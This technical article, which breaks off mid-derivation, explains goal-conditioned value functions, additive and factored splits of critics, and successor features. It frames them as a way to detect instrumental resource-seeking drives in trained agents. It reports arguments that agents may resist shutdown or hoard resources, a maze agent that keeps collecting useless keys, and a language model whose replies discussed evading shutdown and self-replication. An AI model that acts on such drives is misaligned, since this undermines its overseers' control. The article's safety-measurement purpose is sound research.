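# Successor features and the goal-independent part of value in agents trained on many goals

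## Values, goals and the question of a shared drive

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions from a numerical score. Many such programs learn more than one task. At the start of each attempt, the trainer describes one of many goals to the program, which learns with practice to estimate how good its present situation is for that goal. Some situations, such as having money, a full battery or several open routes, are good for nearly every goal. A network trained this way may therefore hold something like a general estimate of how good a situation is, regardless of the goal. People who worry about AI systems gathering resources for no good reason might want to measure that estimate, if they can work out what a large one would show.

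### An agent in a workshop

Suppose a workshop robot receives a card each morning that names one job: bolt a steel frame together, replace a tap, take a pump apart, or paint a board. Before it starts, it can go two steps out of its way to fetch a wrench from the wall. The wrench makes the first three jobs much faster but doesn't help with painting.

In the standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2025) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*, the robot is the *agent* and the workshop is its *environment*. The *state*, written s, is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, including where the robot stands, what it holds and how much of the job remains. An *action*, a, is one move. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. After every action, the agent receives a *reward*, r, which is a number. In the workshop, the reward is 1 at the step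 that completes the job on the card and 0 at every other step, so the robot gets no reward for holding a wrench.

An agent should care about later rewards as well as the next one, and the usual way to add them up is the discounted *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task could go on forever, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. If painting the board takes 15 steps, a pointless trip to the wrench that adds two steps reduces the value of the reward by about 0.02. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and would have no reason to fetch a tool for any job.

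The *value function* V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. A close relative, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. Both are forecasts. For the best possible policy, the value of a state obeys a rule known as Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for the action, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over any randomness. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

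A program can learn these forecasts without a map of the workshop. The method that Murphy describes under the name temporal difference learning nudges each estimate, by a small step size η, towards what the next moment reveals:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The first time the robot happens to finish a frame, the value estimate rises for the state just before the end. On a later attempt, the estimate also rises for the state before that one, because it leads to a state with a high estimate. After enough attempts, the estimate has risen for every state back to the one where the robot lifts the wrench off the wall. Holding the wrench now has a high value, although the robot has never received a reward for holding it. Means acquire value this way in every system of this kind.

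In many systems, one network, the *actor*, holds the policy, and a second, the *critic*, estimates the value function. Training uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, making actions more likely when they turn out better than estimated and less likely when they turn out worse.

### Many goals in one network

The card makes the robot a *goal-conditioned agent*, meaning that it receives a description of its current goal as an input and has trained on many such goals. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches a particular goal state and 0 otherwise. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for breaking long tasks into parts, defines a goal more generally as a vector that describes it to the network, a reward function that scores states, and a continuation function that sets the timescale. Under both definitions, the value function takes the goal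 as a second input. V(s,g) is the value of state s when the goal is g, so the same state can have a much higher value under one card than under another.

An engineer could train a separate critic for each goal, and an earlier system called Horde did roughly that. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, used a single network for all goals. They pictured the values as a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The agent will never visit most of the cells, but a network can fill them in if the columns have enough in common. In a small maze of four rooms, they trained a network only on goals in three rooms, and its values were good enough to guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

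That result matters here because a single network, unlike a separate critic for each goal, has an obvious place to store how useful wrenches are in general. The network is efficient because it stores whatever holds across goals only once, and that could include the fact that some states are useful for almost any goal.

### Means and ends

Philosophers separate final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applies the distinction to survival, arguing that an artificial agent might place no final value on continuing to exist and still protect itself in a wide range of conditions, because it could not otherwise reach its goal. In the workshop, the reward function specifies the end (a finished job), while the value function combines the value of means and ends in one number.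 We therefore can't tell from a value of 0.8 for standing at the bench with the wrench in hand whether that state is valued for its own sake or for what it leads to.

One robot fetches the wrench when the card is for the frame, the tap or the pump, but walks past it when the card is for painting. A second robot fetches the wrench every time, even on painting days, when the trip only delays the job. The second robot has a *drive*, which is a disposition to obtain something even when it does not help with the current goal. The first robot has no drive, even though it may value the wrench very highly on three cards out of four.

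An observer's hunch about what a painting robot needs is not enough to show that a means is useless to it. The lids on the paint tins might stick, for example, and the robot might have found that a wrench gets them off. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to produce 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cares about. A means is therefore useless only if it makes no difference to the reward that actually follows, or lowers it.

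The best-known argument that machines will seek resources treats resources only as a means to other goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from the year before, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, since it wins no games while it is off, and that AI systems will want space, time, matter and energy because these help with almost all goals. A later post on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes the condition explicit: a system that wants to play good chess should try to get more resources if they help it play better. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore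 likely to pursue them. As an exception, Bostrom notes that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it has no easy way to acquire them or cannot turn them into anything it can use.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning anything a goal-seeking system will tend to do unless something counteracts it. The first robot's sensible trips to the wrench would qualify. Bostrom objected that the word suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. The thesis does not cover the second robot's habit, since it gives no reason to expect an agent to fetch a wrench when its goal is to paint a board.

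Critics have questioned the thesis even as a claim about means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it into the claim that some things would help with many goals and the claim that agents will pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. For example, Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts, because it is often impossible to tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, notes that the empirical evidence remains limited.

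In at least one clean laboratory case, an agent kept seeking a means after it had stopped being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward; picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys could never open anything and the delay lowered its discounted return. This agent had a single task and no goal input, so the result is little direct evidence about training on many goals. It does show that a network can learn to get keys when its trainers meant it to open chests, and that its performance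 in training need not reveal this. Thorstad replies that examples like this depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. That is probably right about the explanation, but a system that can explain the mistake might still make it.

### A possible sign of a drive, and the trouble with it

A drive, by definition, does not depend on the goal, so it seems natural to look for one in the part of an agent's values that does not depend on the goal either. The critic of a goal-conditioned agent, V(s,g), can be split into a term that depends only on the state and a term that also depends on the goal. If the state-only term is large, and is highest in states where the agent holds resources or has many options open, it might be internal evidence of a drive. This proposal has some appeal because a bonus for holding the wrench that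 enters the value under every card would also apply on painting days, and would pull the robot towards the wall unless something else in the network cancelled it.

But good forecasting also produces a shared term. Suppose the first robot, which leaves the wrench alone when it has a board to paint, has a critic that makes no errors. Holding the wrench raises the expected return a good deal for the frame, the tap and the pump, and not at all for the board, so the average over the four cards is well above zero. The second robot's critic might add a somewhat smaller amount under all four cards and produce the same average, so the average alone would not show which robot it came from.

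The average also depends on the *goal distribution*, or how often each goal occurs. If nine in ten cards were for painting, the first robot's shared term for the wrench would shrink almost to zero, even though none of its individual forecasts had changed. The definition of the *goal-independent component* of value must therefore specify a goal distribution. The component is the average of V(s,g) over that distribution, minus the average over all states and goals.

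*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures power with a quantity called POWER, a rescaled version of a state's average value across many reward functions for an agent that acts optimally under each. An agent that only pursued its given goal, and did so perfectly, would still put a high average value on money. The paper also cites the regularities that Schaul and colleagues learned across goals as a hint that some states are valuable under many reward functions. On that reading, the shared structure comes from the world and the network has learned it. Successor features and other designs that explicitly separate forecasts from goals leave the same ambiguity about whether value shared across goals reflects the world or a drive in the agent.

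Looking inside the network can help because the two robots may behave identically on familiar goals. If painting never came up in training, both fetched the wrench every day, and both were right to. Their behavior would differ only under a new card, perhaps when a mistake would be serious, but the network's internal estimates can be inspected before then.

Research on language models has run into the same limit. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test prompts to successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A second model judged whether each reply expressed instrumental reasoning, for example about evading shutdown or self-replication. The share of such replies was 25.0% before the last two stages of training, 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning,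 and 11.8% at the end. Two judge models agreed on only about 55% of the replies at the peak, so the 46.1% figure is uncertain. Even a firm figure would not show whether any goal produced the replies, and the researchers say that settling this "requires looking inside the model".

Examining the internals of an actor-critic agent is complicated because the actor and the critic can learn different things. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level, and then moved the coin. The actor had learned to head right, while the critic had learned to put a high value on the place where the coin used to be.

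## Splitting a table of values into shared and goal-specific parts

An experimenter can fill in the whole table of values by running a goal-conditioned agent's critic on every pair of state and goal. Averaging then separates the value a state has across all goals from the value it has only for some goals.

### Rows, columns and a remainder

This example uses the workshop robot again, with only two states and invented values. This time, holding the wrench delays painting, because the robot has only one gripper and must hang up the wrench before it can pick up a brush.

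| | Frame | Tap | Pump | Board | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With wrench | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Without wrench | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Column average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Any table of this kind splits exactly into four terms:

V(s,g) = m + a(s) + b(g) + c(s,g)

Here m is the average of all the cells, 0.55. The goal-independent component is the state's average effect, a(s), which is the average of its row minus m. It is +0.10 with the wrench and −0.10 without it. The goal's average effect, b(g), is the average of its column minus m, and it ranges from +0.15 for the frame to −0.15 for the board. The *interaction*, c(s,g), is what remains of a cell's value after subtracting m, a(s), and b(g). For the frame with the wrench, it is 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.10. It is also 0.10 for the tap and the pump, but −0.30 for the board. Without the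 wrench, all four signs flip.

A two-way analysis of variance compares the sizes of these terms by averaging the square of each over the eight cells. The average is 0.0100 for the state term, 0.0125 for the goal term and 0.0300 for the interaction. These add up to 0.0525, the variance of the whole table, so the state accounts for about 19% of the variance, the goal for 24% and the interaction for 57%.

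In this table, holding the wrench raises the shared term a(s) by 0.20, whichever card the robot is given. On painting days, the interaction lowers the value by 0.60, so the robot is 0.40 worse off with the wrench and doesn't go to the wall for it. If an experimenter deleted the interaction from the critic, the robot would fetch the wrench even on painting days.

The shares add up to 100% only if every state occurs with every goal in the same proportions. A log of the robot's ordinary days does not meet this condition, since the robot holds the wrench far more often on frame days than on painting days. Averages over the log would mix the benefit of holding a wrench with the benefit of having drawn an easy card. Running the critic on the full grid of states and goals avoids this, although the critic's estimates may be poor for pairs the robot seldom meets.

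### When is the shared part large?

Suppose the experimenter never thought of painting and tested the critic on only the other three jobs. The wrench now adds exactly 0.40 to every value in the table. The state's share rises from 19% to about 86%, the goal's share is 14%, and the interaction disappears, even though the robot and its critic have not changed.

More painting cards would shrink the shared part, as they did for the earlier robot, and could even reverse it here. If half of all cards were for painting and the other three jobs split the rest equally, both row averages would be 0.50. With a larger share of painting cards, the goal-independent component would rank the wrench lower.

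The share also depends on the reward for each job. If the frame earns a reward of 10 instead of 1, its column reads 9 and 5, but the best way to do each job stays the same. The two measures of the goal-independent component then move in opposite directions. The wrench's average effect rises more than fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.55, while the state's share of the variance falls to about 3%, less than a fifth of its earlier value, because most of the variance now comes from the gap between the frame and the other jobs.

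Multiplying every job's reward by 10 would leave the shares unchanged and make a(s) ten times larger. Researchers often make changes like this for practical reasons. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) replace the usual rewards of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere with 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, because training works better that way. The value of a state d steps from its goal then changes from γ^d to −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, every difference between two values becomes 100 times larger, so the wrench's +0.10 would become +10.

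Park and colleagues also convert values into distances to a goal, measured in steps, by taking the logarithm to base γ. The same conversion works for the workshop values if they all come from discounting a single reward at the end of a job. The state's share of the table then drops from 19% to 7%, mainly because the logarithm stretches the gap between 0.2 and 0.6 for the board more than the other gaps.

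The term b(g) doesn't affect behavior, because the robot can't swap its card in the middle of a job and b(g) is therefore the same for every option it has. Leaving that term out makes the measure steadier. The state then accounts for 25% of what remains in the original table, and 29% after the increase in the frame's reward. The list of goals still matters just as much, since the figure is 100% without the board. Calling the shared part of a critic "large" is therefore meaningless without a stated goal distribution and reward scale, and the set of states should be given too.

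### Products instead of sums

The additive split gives each state a single number. A more flexible description gives each state a short list of numbers, φ(s), and each goal a list of the same length, ψ(g). To get a value, multiply the matching entries and add up the products:

V(s,g) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

The length n is the *rank*. A factorization is *low-rank* when n is much smaller than the number of states or goals. In a building, φ₁ might measure how far east a state lies, and ψ₁ how much a goal favors the east. The sum m + a(s) + b(g) is a special case of rank 2, with state list (m + a(s), 1) and goal list (1, b(g)).

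φ₁(s) need not measure the general worth of a state, since it can be quite different from the average a(s). In singular value decomposition, the usual method of factorizing, the first term is the single product that comes closest to the table in squared error. For the workshop, φ₁ is 0.85 with the wrench and 0.52 without it, a ratio of 1.63, whereas the ratio of the row averages is 1.44. The first product alone accounts for 93% of the sum of the squared entries, but it ranks the two states in the wrong order for painting, giving values of 0.41 with the wrench and 0.25 without it when the true values are 0.2 and 0.6.

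Many factorizations also give the same table. For example, the state's list could be (1, 0) with the wrench and (0, 1) without it, and each goal's list could be its own column of the table, such as (0.9, 0.5) for the frame. This reproduces every cell, but φ₁ now indicates only whether the robot is holding a wrench. In general, we can multiply all the state lists by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the goal lists without altering any value.

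The average effect survives all such changes. If ψ̄ is the average of the goal lists over the chosen goal distribution, then

a(s) = φ(s)·ψ̄ − m

In the factorization just given, ψ̄ is (0.65, 0.45), and the result for holding the wrench is again 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. Finding the goal-independent component of a factored critic therefore requires combining all the entries in the state's list, weighted by the average goal list, rather than picking one.

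*Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a factored critic, a move from s to s′ changes the value by ψ(g)·(φ(s′) − φ(s)), so the goal's list ψ(g) is the direction in which value rises for that goal. Likewise, ψ̄ is the direction in which the average value rises. The slope of the average value is the goal-independent component, which remains if most of the goals' lists point in similar directions but can disappear if they point in very different directions and cancel.

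### From fragments to factors

Researchers looked for common structure in the values of many goals before today's deep networks existed. In *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, Foster and Dayan (2002) studied three grid mazes of 96, 98 and 256 states, in which any state could be the goal. The value of a state was the expected number of moves to the goal, so low values were good. They noticed that the optimal values for two goals in the same maze could differ almost everywhere and still jump sharply in the same places, across the walls.

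Their model divided a maze into fragments. A number πᵢ(s), which did not depend on the goal, gave the degree to which state s belonged to fragment i, and eᵢ(g) gave the typical value inside that fragment when the goal was g. The predicted value was the sum of πᵢ(s)eᵢ(g) over the fragments, which is a factorization in which each state's memberships must be positive and sum to 1. The program fitted the model using only the values, without coordinates or a map. It repeatedly picked a goal at random, found the fragment values that best explained that goal's column, and shifted each state's membership slightly towards the fragments that had explained its value best.

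Values for very few goals were enough to produce sensible fragments. In the two-room maze with 98 states, two goals yielded four fragments that followed the walls, although the result was worse when the goals were close together. In the four-room maze with 256 states, four goals gave nearly the same fragments as all 256.

Foster and Dayan then tested whether the fragments helped an agent learn. They added the fragment memberships as inputs to an ordinary actor-critic agent, which kept a separate entry for each state. On 96 new goals in the two-room maze, this agent learned faster than the same agent without fragments or with random ones. When the agent learned something about one state, the fragments generalized it to the rest of the room, and the separate entries added detail later.

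The goals in this model share a grouping of states. A membership πᵢ(s) doesn't indicate whether fragment i is a good place to be, so "goal-independent" has a different meaning here than it does for a(s). Much of the later literature follows Foster and Dayan in using the term for a description of states that is useful under any goal. In a further experiment, they came closer to the additive split. As printed, their equation adds a weight for the agent's fragment, a weight for the goal's fragment and a weight for the pair to a full lookup table of states and goals. But the equation doesn't require the weights to average to zero, so training could store the same value in any of these terms, and a large weight on the agent's fragment would not by itself imply a large a(s).

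Schaul and colleagues replaced the fragments with unrestricted factors and used neural networks. They call their single network for all goals a *universal value function approximator*. In one version, they factorized the table of known values, then trained one network to turn a state into its list and another to do the same for a goal. In small mazes with deadly lava, this was about ten times faster than training the whole system at once to predict values.

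A rank-3 factorization was enough to reproduce the main pattern of values in a four-room maze. The first factor appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. The first factor is probably similar to the average value here, because a state in the open is fewer steps from most goals than a corner is. If so, it reflects the layout of the maze, since the agent earned no reward for standing in the middle of a room.

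Schaul and colleagues also measured how well an agent would behave if it acted on the reconstructed values, scoring random behavior 0 and optimal behavior 1. As they raised the rank, this score soon levelled off at 1, while the error in the values kept falling, so much of the numerical detail in the table made no difference to what the agent did. In the workshop, by contrast, the 7% that the first factor missed decided whether the robot would bring a wrench to a painting job. The amount of variance a component explains is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on behavior. The choice of rank also depends on the purpose. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) used a rank of 50 to reproduce values accurately for 25 goals in a four-room maze, with a larger table that also covered multi-step skills.

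Generalizing to new goals was harder than filling in missing cells. The network that Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms scored 24% (± 8 points) on the same scale for goals in the fourth room, clearly better than random movement but far from optimal.

### When the goal's part needs to know the state

In the factorizations so far, a goal's list is the same wherever the agent is. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, argued that this is too restrictive for complex tasks. If a goal is directly behind a wall, for example, the agent should head towards it from most of the room, but close to the wall it should turn away and go around the end. If the goal supplies one fixed direction, the state's list alone must account for the wall's effect, and must do so correctly for every goal behind it.

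In principle a long enough list can manage this, since products of this kind can approximate any continuous function of two inputs as closely as desired. Hong and colleagues used lists of only 16 numbers. They compared the older form, Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a)·ψ(g), with one in which the second factor also receives the state:

Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a)·ψ(s,g)

They describe f as "what happens next" and ψ as "where to go". The new form learned faster than the alternatives on six of eight tasks in which a simulated robot hand turns blocks, eggs and pens, and about as fast on the other two.

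In a further test, they replaced the product in the critic with a weighted sum of two parts, one depending on the state and action and the other on the state and goal. This worked poorly. Such a critic ranks the actions in a given state in the same order for every goal, because the part that contains the goal is the same for every action. An agent that pursues many goals therefore needs a critic in which the effect of an action can depend on the goal, however much value the goals share.

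In the other test, they trained a simulated robot arm on goals in one region and then moved the goals elsewhere. If f held only knowledge that applies to any goal, retraining ψ alone should have been enough. The arm adapted faster this way than with an ordinary undivided critic, but did considerably worse than when they retrained both parts. So f probably held something specific to the old goals, even though it had never received a goal as input. The researchers suggest that limited data or the freedom to scale f up and ψ down may be responsible. Scaling is only part of that freedom. Because both parts see the state, a different invertible matrix could transform the lists at each state without changing any value.

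### What the work since 2025 changes

*Shift Before You Learn* (Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2025) shows that it is only partly true that value tables are naturally low-rank, a view the early experiments encouraged. The paper studies the *successor measure*, a table of how much discounted time an agent with a fixed policy will spend at each place from each starting place. Its columns give the values of reaching different goals under that policy. A table is close to low-rank when most of its singular values, which measure the strength of each factor, are near zero. The paper proves that no singular value of the successor measure can fall below 1/(1+γ), which is 0.51 when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

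The first few steps are the obstacle, because each state has its own immediate neighbors and no short list of factors can describe them all. If the table counts only visits after those steps, the coarse layout begins to dominate. For a random walk in a four-room maze, the researchers proved that four factors are enough once the table skips a modest number of steps. In a maze with 104 states, skipping steps also helped agents reach their goals when they acted on low-rank tables. But when the researchers estimated the table from experience, skipping about three steps worked best, because the distant future is harder to learn.

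This doesn't contradict the four-room result of 2015, which concerned the best policy for each goal rather than one fixed policy. It suggests that the goals in a maze share the rooms and the doors between them. The last few steps are specific to each goal.

Engineers also have reason to avoid factored critics, though the evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues describe a goal by its distances from all other states, in effect using its whole column of the table as its description. They learn a compressed version with a factored value network. But agents that acted directly on the factored values did worse on five of six tasks than agents that used a separate, undivided value network. The exception was a large maze for a four-legged robot, where the success rate was 58% with the factored values and 28% with the undivided network. They attribute the losses to the limited flexibility of the product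 form in practice. Zemtsov and colleagues have since recovered good behavior from factored values by training another network to predict how each action changes the state's list.

An undivided critic has no state list or goal list to inspect, but the additive split still applies because the averages can be computed from the critic's outputs alone.

It is also less clear than the robot-hand results suggested whether the goal's description should depend on the state. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that adjusts Park and colleagues' goal descriptions to the agent's current state. Success improved on all but one of the navigation tasks that gave the agent its state directly, but it stayed level or fell on manipulation tasks and puzzles.

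The quality of the goal description may hardly matter for navigation. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) computed exact distances in mazes and deliberately corrupted them. With the heaviest corruption of one kind, the descriptions still ranked nearby goals correctly but tended to rank distant goals in reverse. Success fell by 5 to 6 points, which was within the noise. Improving the description of the agent's own position helped far more. In the large maze for the four-legged robot, adding 256 fixed wave-like functions of its coordinates raised success from 32% to 84%. So finding an orderly arrangement of goals inside a network doesn't show that the agent's behavior relies on it.

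A table of V(s,g) can be perfectly accurate and still lack information an agent needs to choose actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) distinguishes goal descriptions that are good enough to predict values from those that are good enough to choose actions. Suppose one goal is a step to the agent's left and another is a step to its right. Both have the same value, so a description that merges them predicts the value perfectly but doesn't show which way to go. A table of Q(s,a,g), with a row for each state and action, would keep these two goals apart, because stepping left reaches one and moves away from the other.

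*Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (Capone, Falorsi and colleagues, 2026) builds on successor features, which separate predictions of what the agent will encounter from the rewards attached to it. The actor and critic use the same set of weights, which depends on the goal. The critic applies these weights to a set of basic value functions, and the actor applies them to a set of basic movements. After being trained to walk in eight directions, a simulated four-legged robot could also walk in the directions between them with only a small loss of performance.

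When the researchers enlarged the weights by hand, the robot's speed changed, although speed had never been a training target. This is expected, because doubling the weights doubles the actor's average movement commands. In the critic, doubling the weights doubles every value, along with its goal-independent component, but doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

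## Successor features: what they separate and what they do not

Successor features give a meaning to the state's list and the goal's list in a factorized critic, which factorizing alone does not do. The state's list becomes a forecast of what the agent will encounter, and the goal's list becomes a set of weights for how much each of those things is worth under that goal.

### From visit counts to successor features

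The idea goes back to Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) survey in *Predictive representations*. The successor representation is a table with an entry for each pair of places. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the entry M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits discounted.

Suppose a robot's policy takes it from the door to the bench in one step and then to the storeroom, where it stays, and suppose γ is 0.5. For a start at the door, the entry for the bench is 1. The entry for the storeroom is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which also comes to 1. To get the value of a state, multiply each count by the reward at that place and add up the results:

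V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′)

If the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the bench and 4 for every step in the storeroom, the door is worth 5. If the storeroom reward drops to 0, the door is worth 1, and the robot can work this out at once because the visit counts haven't changed. With an ordinary value function, it would need fresh experience to correct the estimate for every state that leads to the storeroom. But the visit counts go out of date if someone locks the storeroom or the robot adopts a different policy.

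A table of visits for every pair of places soon becomes too large to learn. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the places with a short list of features, φ, that describe a single step. A feature might be the amount of ore the agent picks up, or whether it goes through a door. They assumed that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

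r = φ·w

The *goal weights*, w, set how much reward the goal gives to each feature. Barreto and colleagues compare them to an animal's tastes: thirst raises the weight on water, and hunger raises the weight on food. If φ₀, φ₁ and φ₂ are the features at successive steps, the value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …]
= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w
= ψ(s,a)·w

The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the average. What remains inside is ψ, the *successor features*: the expected discounted totals of the features that the agent will meet if it takes action a and then follows its policy. (In the factored critics above, ψ belonged to the goal. In this notation it belongs to the state and action.)

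Successor features obey a Bellman equation of their own, in which the features take the place of the reward:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γψ(s′,π(s′))]

Any method that learns values can therefore learn successor features, one feature at a time. The assumption about rewards does not restrict a single task, since one of the features could be that task's reward, but it becomes restrictive when a short list of features has to serve many tasks.

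### Choosing among stored policies

An agent might have two features, ore and water, and two stored policies. From its present state, the mining policy has successor features (3,1), a discounted total of 3 units of ore and 1 of water. The well policy has (0,2). The agent can evaluate both policies for any goal by multiplying each total by the goal's weight for that feature and adding the results.

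| | Ore goal, w = (1,0) | Water goal, w = (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining policy, ψ = (3,1) | 3 | 1 |
| Well policy, ψ = (0,2) | 0 | 2 |

The agent should mine when the goal is ore and go to the well when the goal is water. It can also use the same forecasts to choose a policy for goals it has never had. If a unit of ore and a unit of water are each worth 1, the mining policy is worth 4 and the well policy is worth 2. The well policy is better only when a unit of water is worth more than three units of ore.

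*Generalized policy improvement* makes this comparison for every action in every state. The agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

π(s) = argmax over a of { max over i of ψᵢ(s,a)·w }

Here ψᵢ holds the successor features of stored policy i. Because the agent repeats the comparison at each step, it can begin by mining and switch to the well policy once the seam runs out. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy in every state, and that it can be better when different policies are best in different states. But if the stored values are off by up to ε, the agent may fall short of its best stored policy by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ is 0.95.

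The guarantee is also limited by the policies in the library. If a new goal penalizes both ore and water, with w = (−1,−1), the stored policies score −4 and −2. The theorem then guarantees only a score of at least −2, although an agent that stood still would score 0.

### A forecast without a preference

The mining policy's forecast of 3 units of ore stays the same whether the current goal rewards ore, ignores it or penalizes it. With a weight of −1 on ore, that forecast gives a value of −3. For a fixed policy, then, successor features separate out a goal-independent prediction of events that includes no preference about them.

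The successor features ψ are different from the goal-independent component of value. For a fixed policy, that component is ψ multiplied by the average goal weights, minus the overall average. If half the goals reward ore and the other half penalize it equally, the average weight on ore is zero, so ψ's forecast of ore adds nothing to the component, however large the forecast is.

A fixed policy isn't much use to an agent with many goals, however. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, point out that in an ordinary goal-conditioned critic the goal does two jobs at once. It determines the reward, and it also determines the policy whose future the critic forecasts. They separated the two by training a network that takes a policy's goal, z, as an input and produces the successor features of the best policy for z. The value of following that policy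 when the actual goal is w is

Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w

This network covers every entry in the ore-and-water table, while an ordinary goal-conditioned critic learns only the two entries where the policy and the goal match, 3 and 2.

But an agent pursuing its current goal uses z = w, so its forecast changes with the goal. The forecast is (3,1) when the goal is ore and (0,2) when the goal is water, because the agent behaves differently for each goal. The product ψ(s,a,w)·w therefore doesn't split value into a goal-independent factor and a goal-dependent one. Putting the average weights into the formula also doesn't give the average value over goals. With w = (½,½), the better stored policy is worth 2, while the agent's values for the two separate goals average 2.5.

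An agent using the design of Borsa and colleagues can handle a new goal in two ways. It can give the network the new goal as z and rely on the network to generalize, as Schaul and colleagues did with ordinary values. Or it can evaluate the policies for its training goals and choose among them by generalized policy improvement. The paper's error bound has one term that grows with the distance between the new goal and the nearest goal in the set the agent considers, and another that grows with the error in the forecasts. Adding the new goal to the set reduces the distance to zero, but the forecast for an unfamiliar goal may be poor.

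Writing value as ψ·w doesn't rule out a bonus that applies under every goal, either. If a faulty network added 0.5 to both entries of each forecast, all four values in the table would be 0.5 too high. With a fixed policy, unusual weights would expose the fault, because the error is 1 for w = (1,1) and 0 for w = (1,−1). This check can fail when the network also receives the goal. The network could then add c·w/(w·w) to its forecast, which raises the value by exactly c under every goal except w = 0. Accurate training would remove this term.

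### Learning the features as well

Someone still has to choose the features. An agent that must reach arbitrary places can use one feature per place, but a good set can be much smaller. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, give the example of a ring of n positions, where the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough. A weighted sum of the two can peak at any position on the ring and fall away on both sides, so it can lead the agent to any goal. In a maze, x and y coordinates describe the agent's position perfectly but don't work as features, because a weighted sum of them always rises in one direction and can't single out a goal in the middle.

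Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoided choosing features by hand. They started from the successor measure, the table of discounted visits that Dubail and colleagues later studied. In a continuous space, where an agent has almost no chance of hitting an exact point, it gives the expected time in a region instead. Their *forward-backward representation* approximates it with a product of two learned lists:

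M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

F summarizes the future that follows from a state and action under the policy for z, and B summarizes the ways of getting to s′. The factor ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. (In the original version, B also depends on an action.)

Multiplying the successor measure by the rewards and adding up gives the value, as it did for the door and the storeroom. Since F doesn't depend on s′, it comes outside the sum:

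Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)·Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′)

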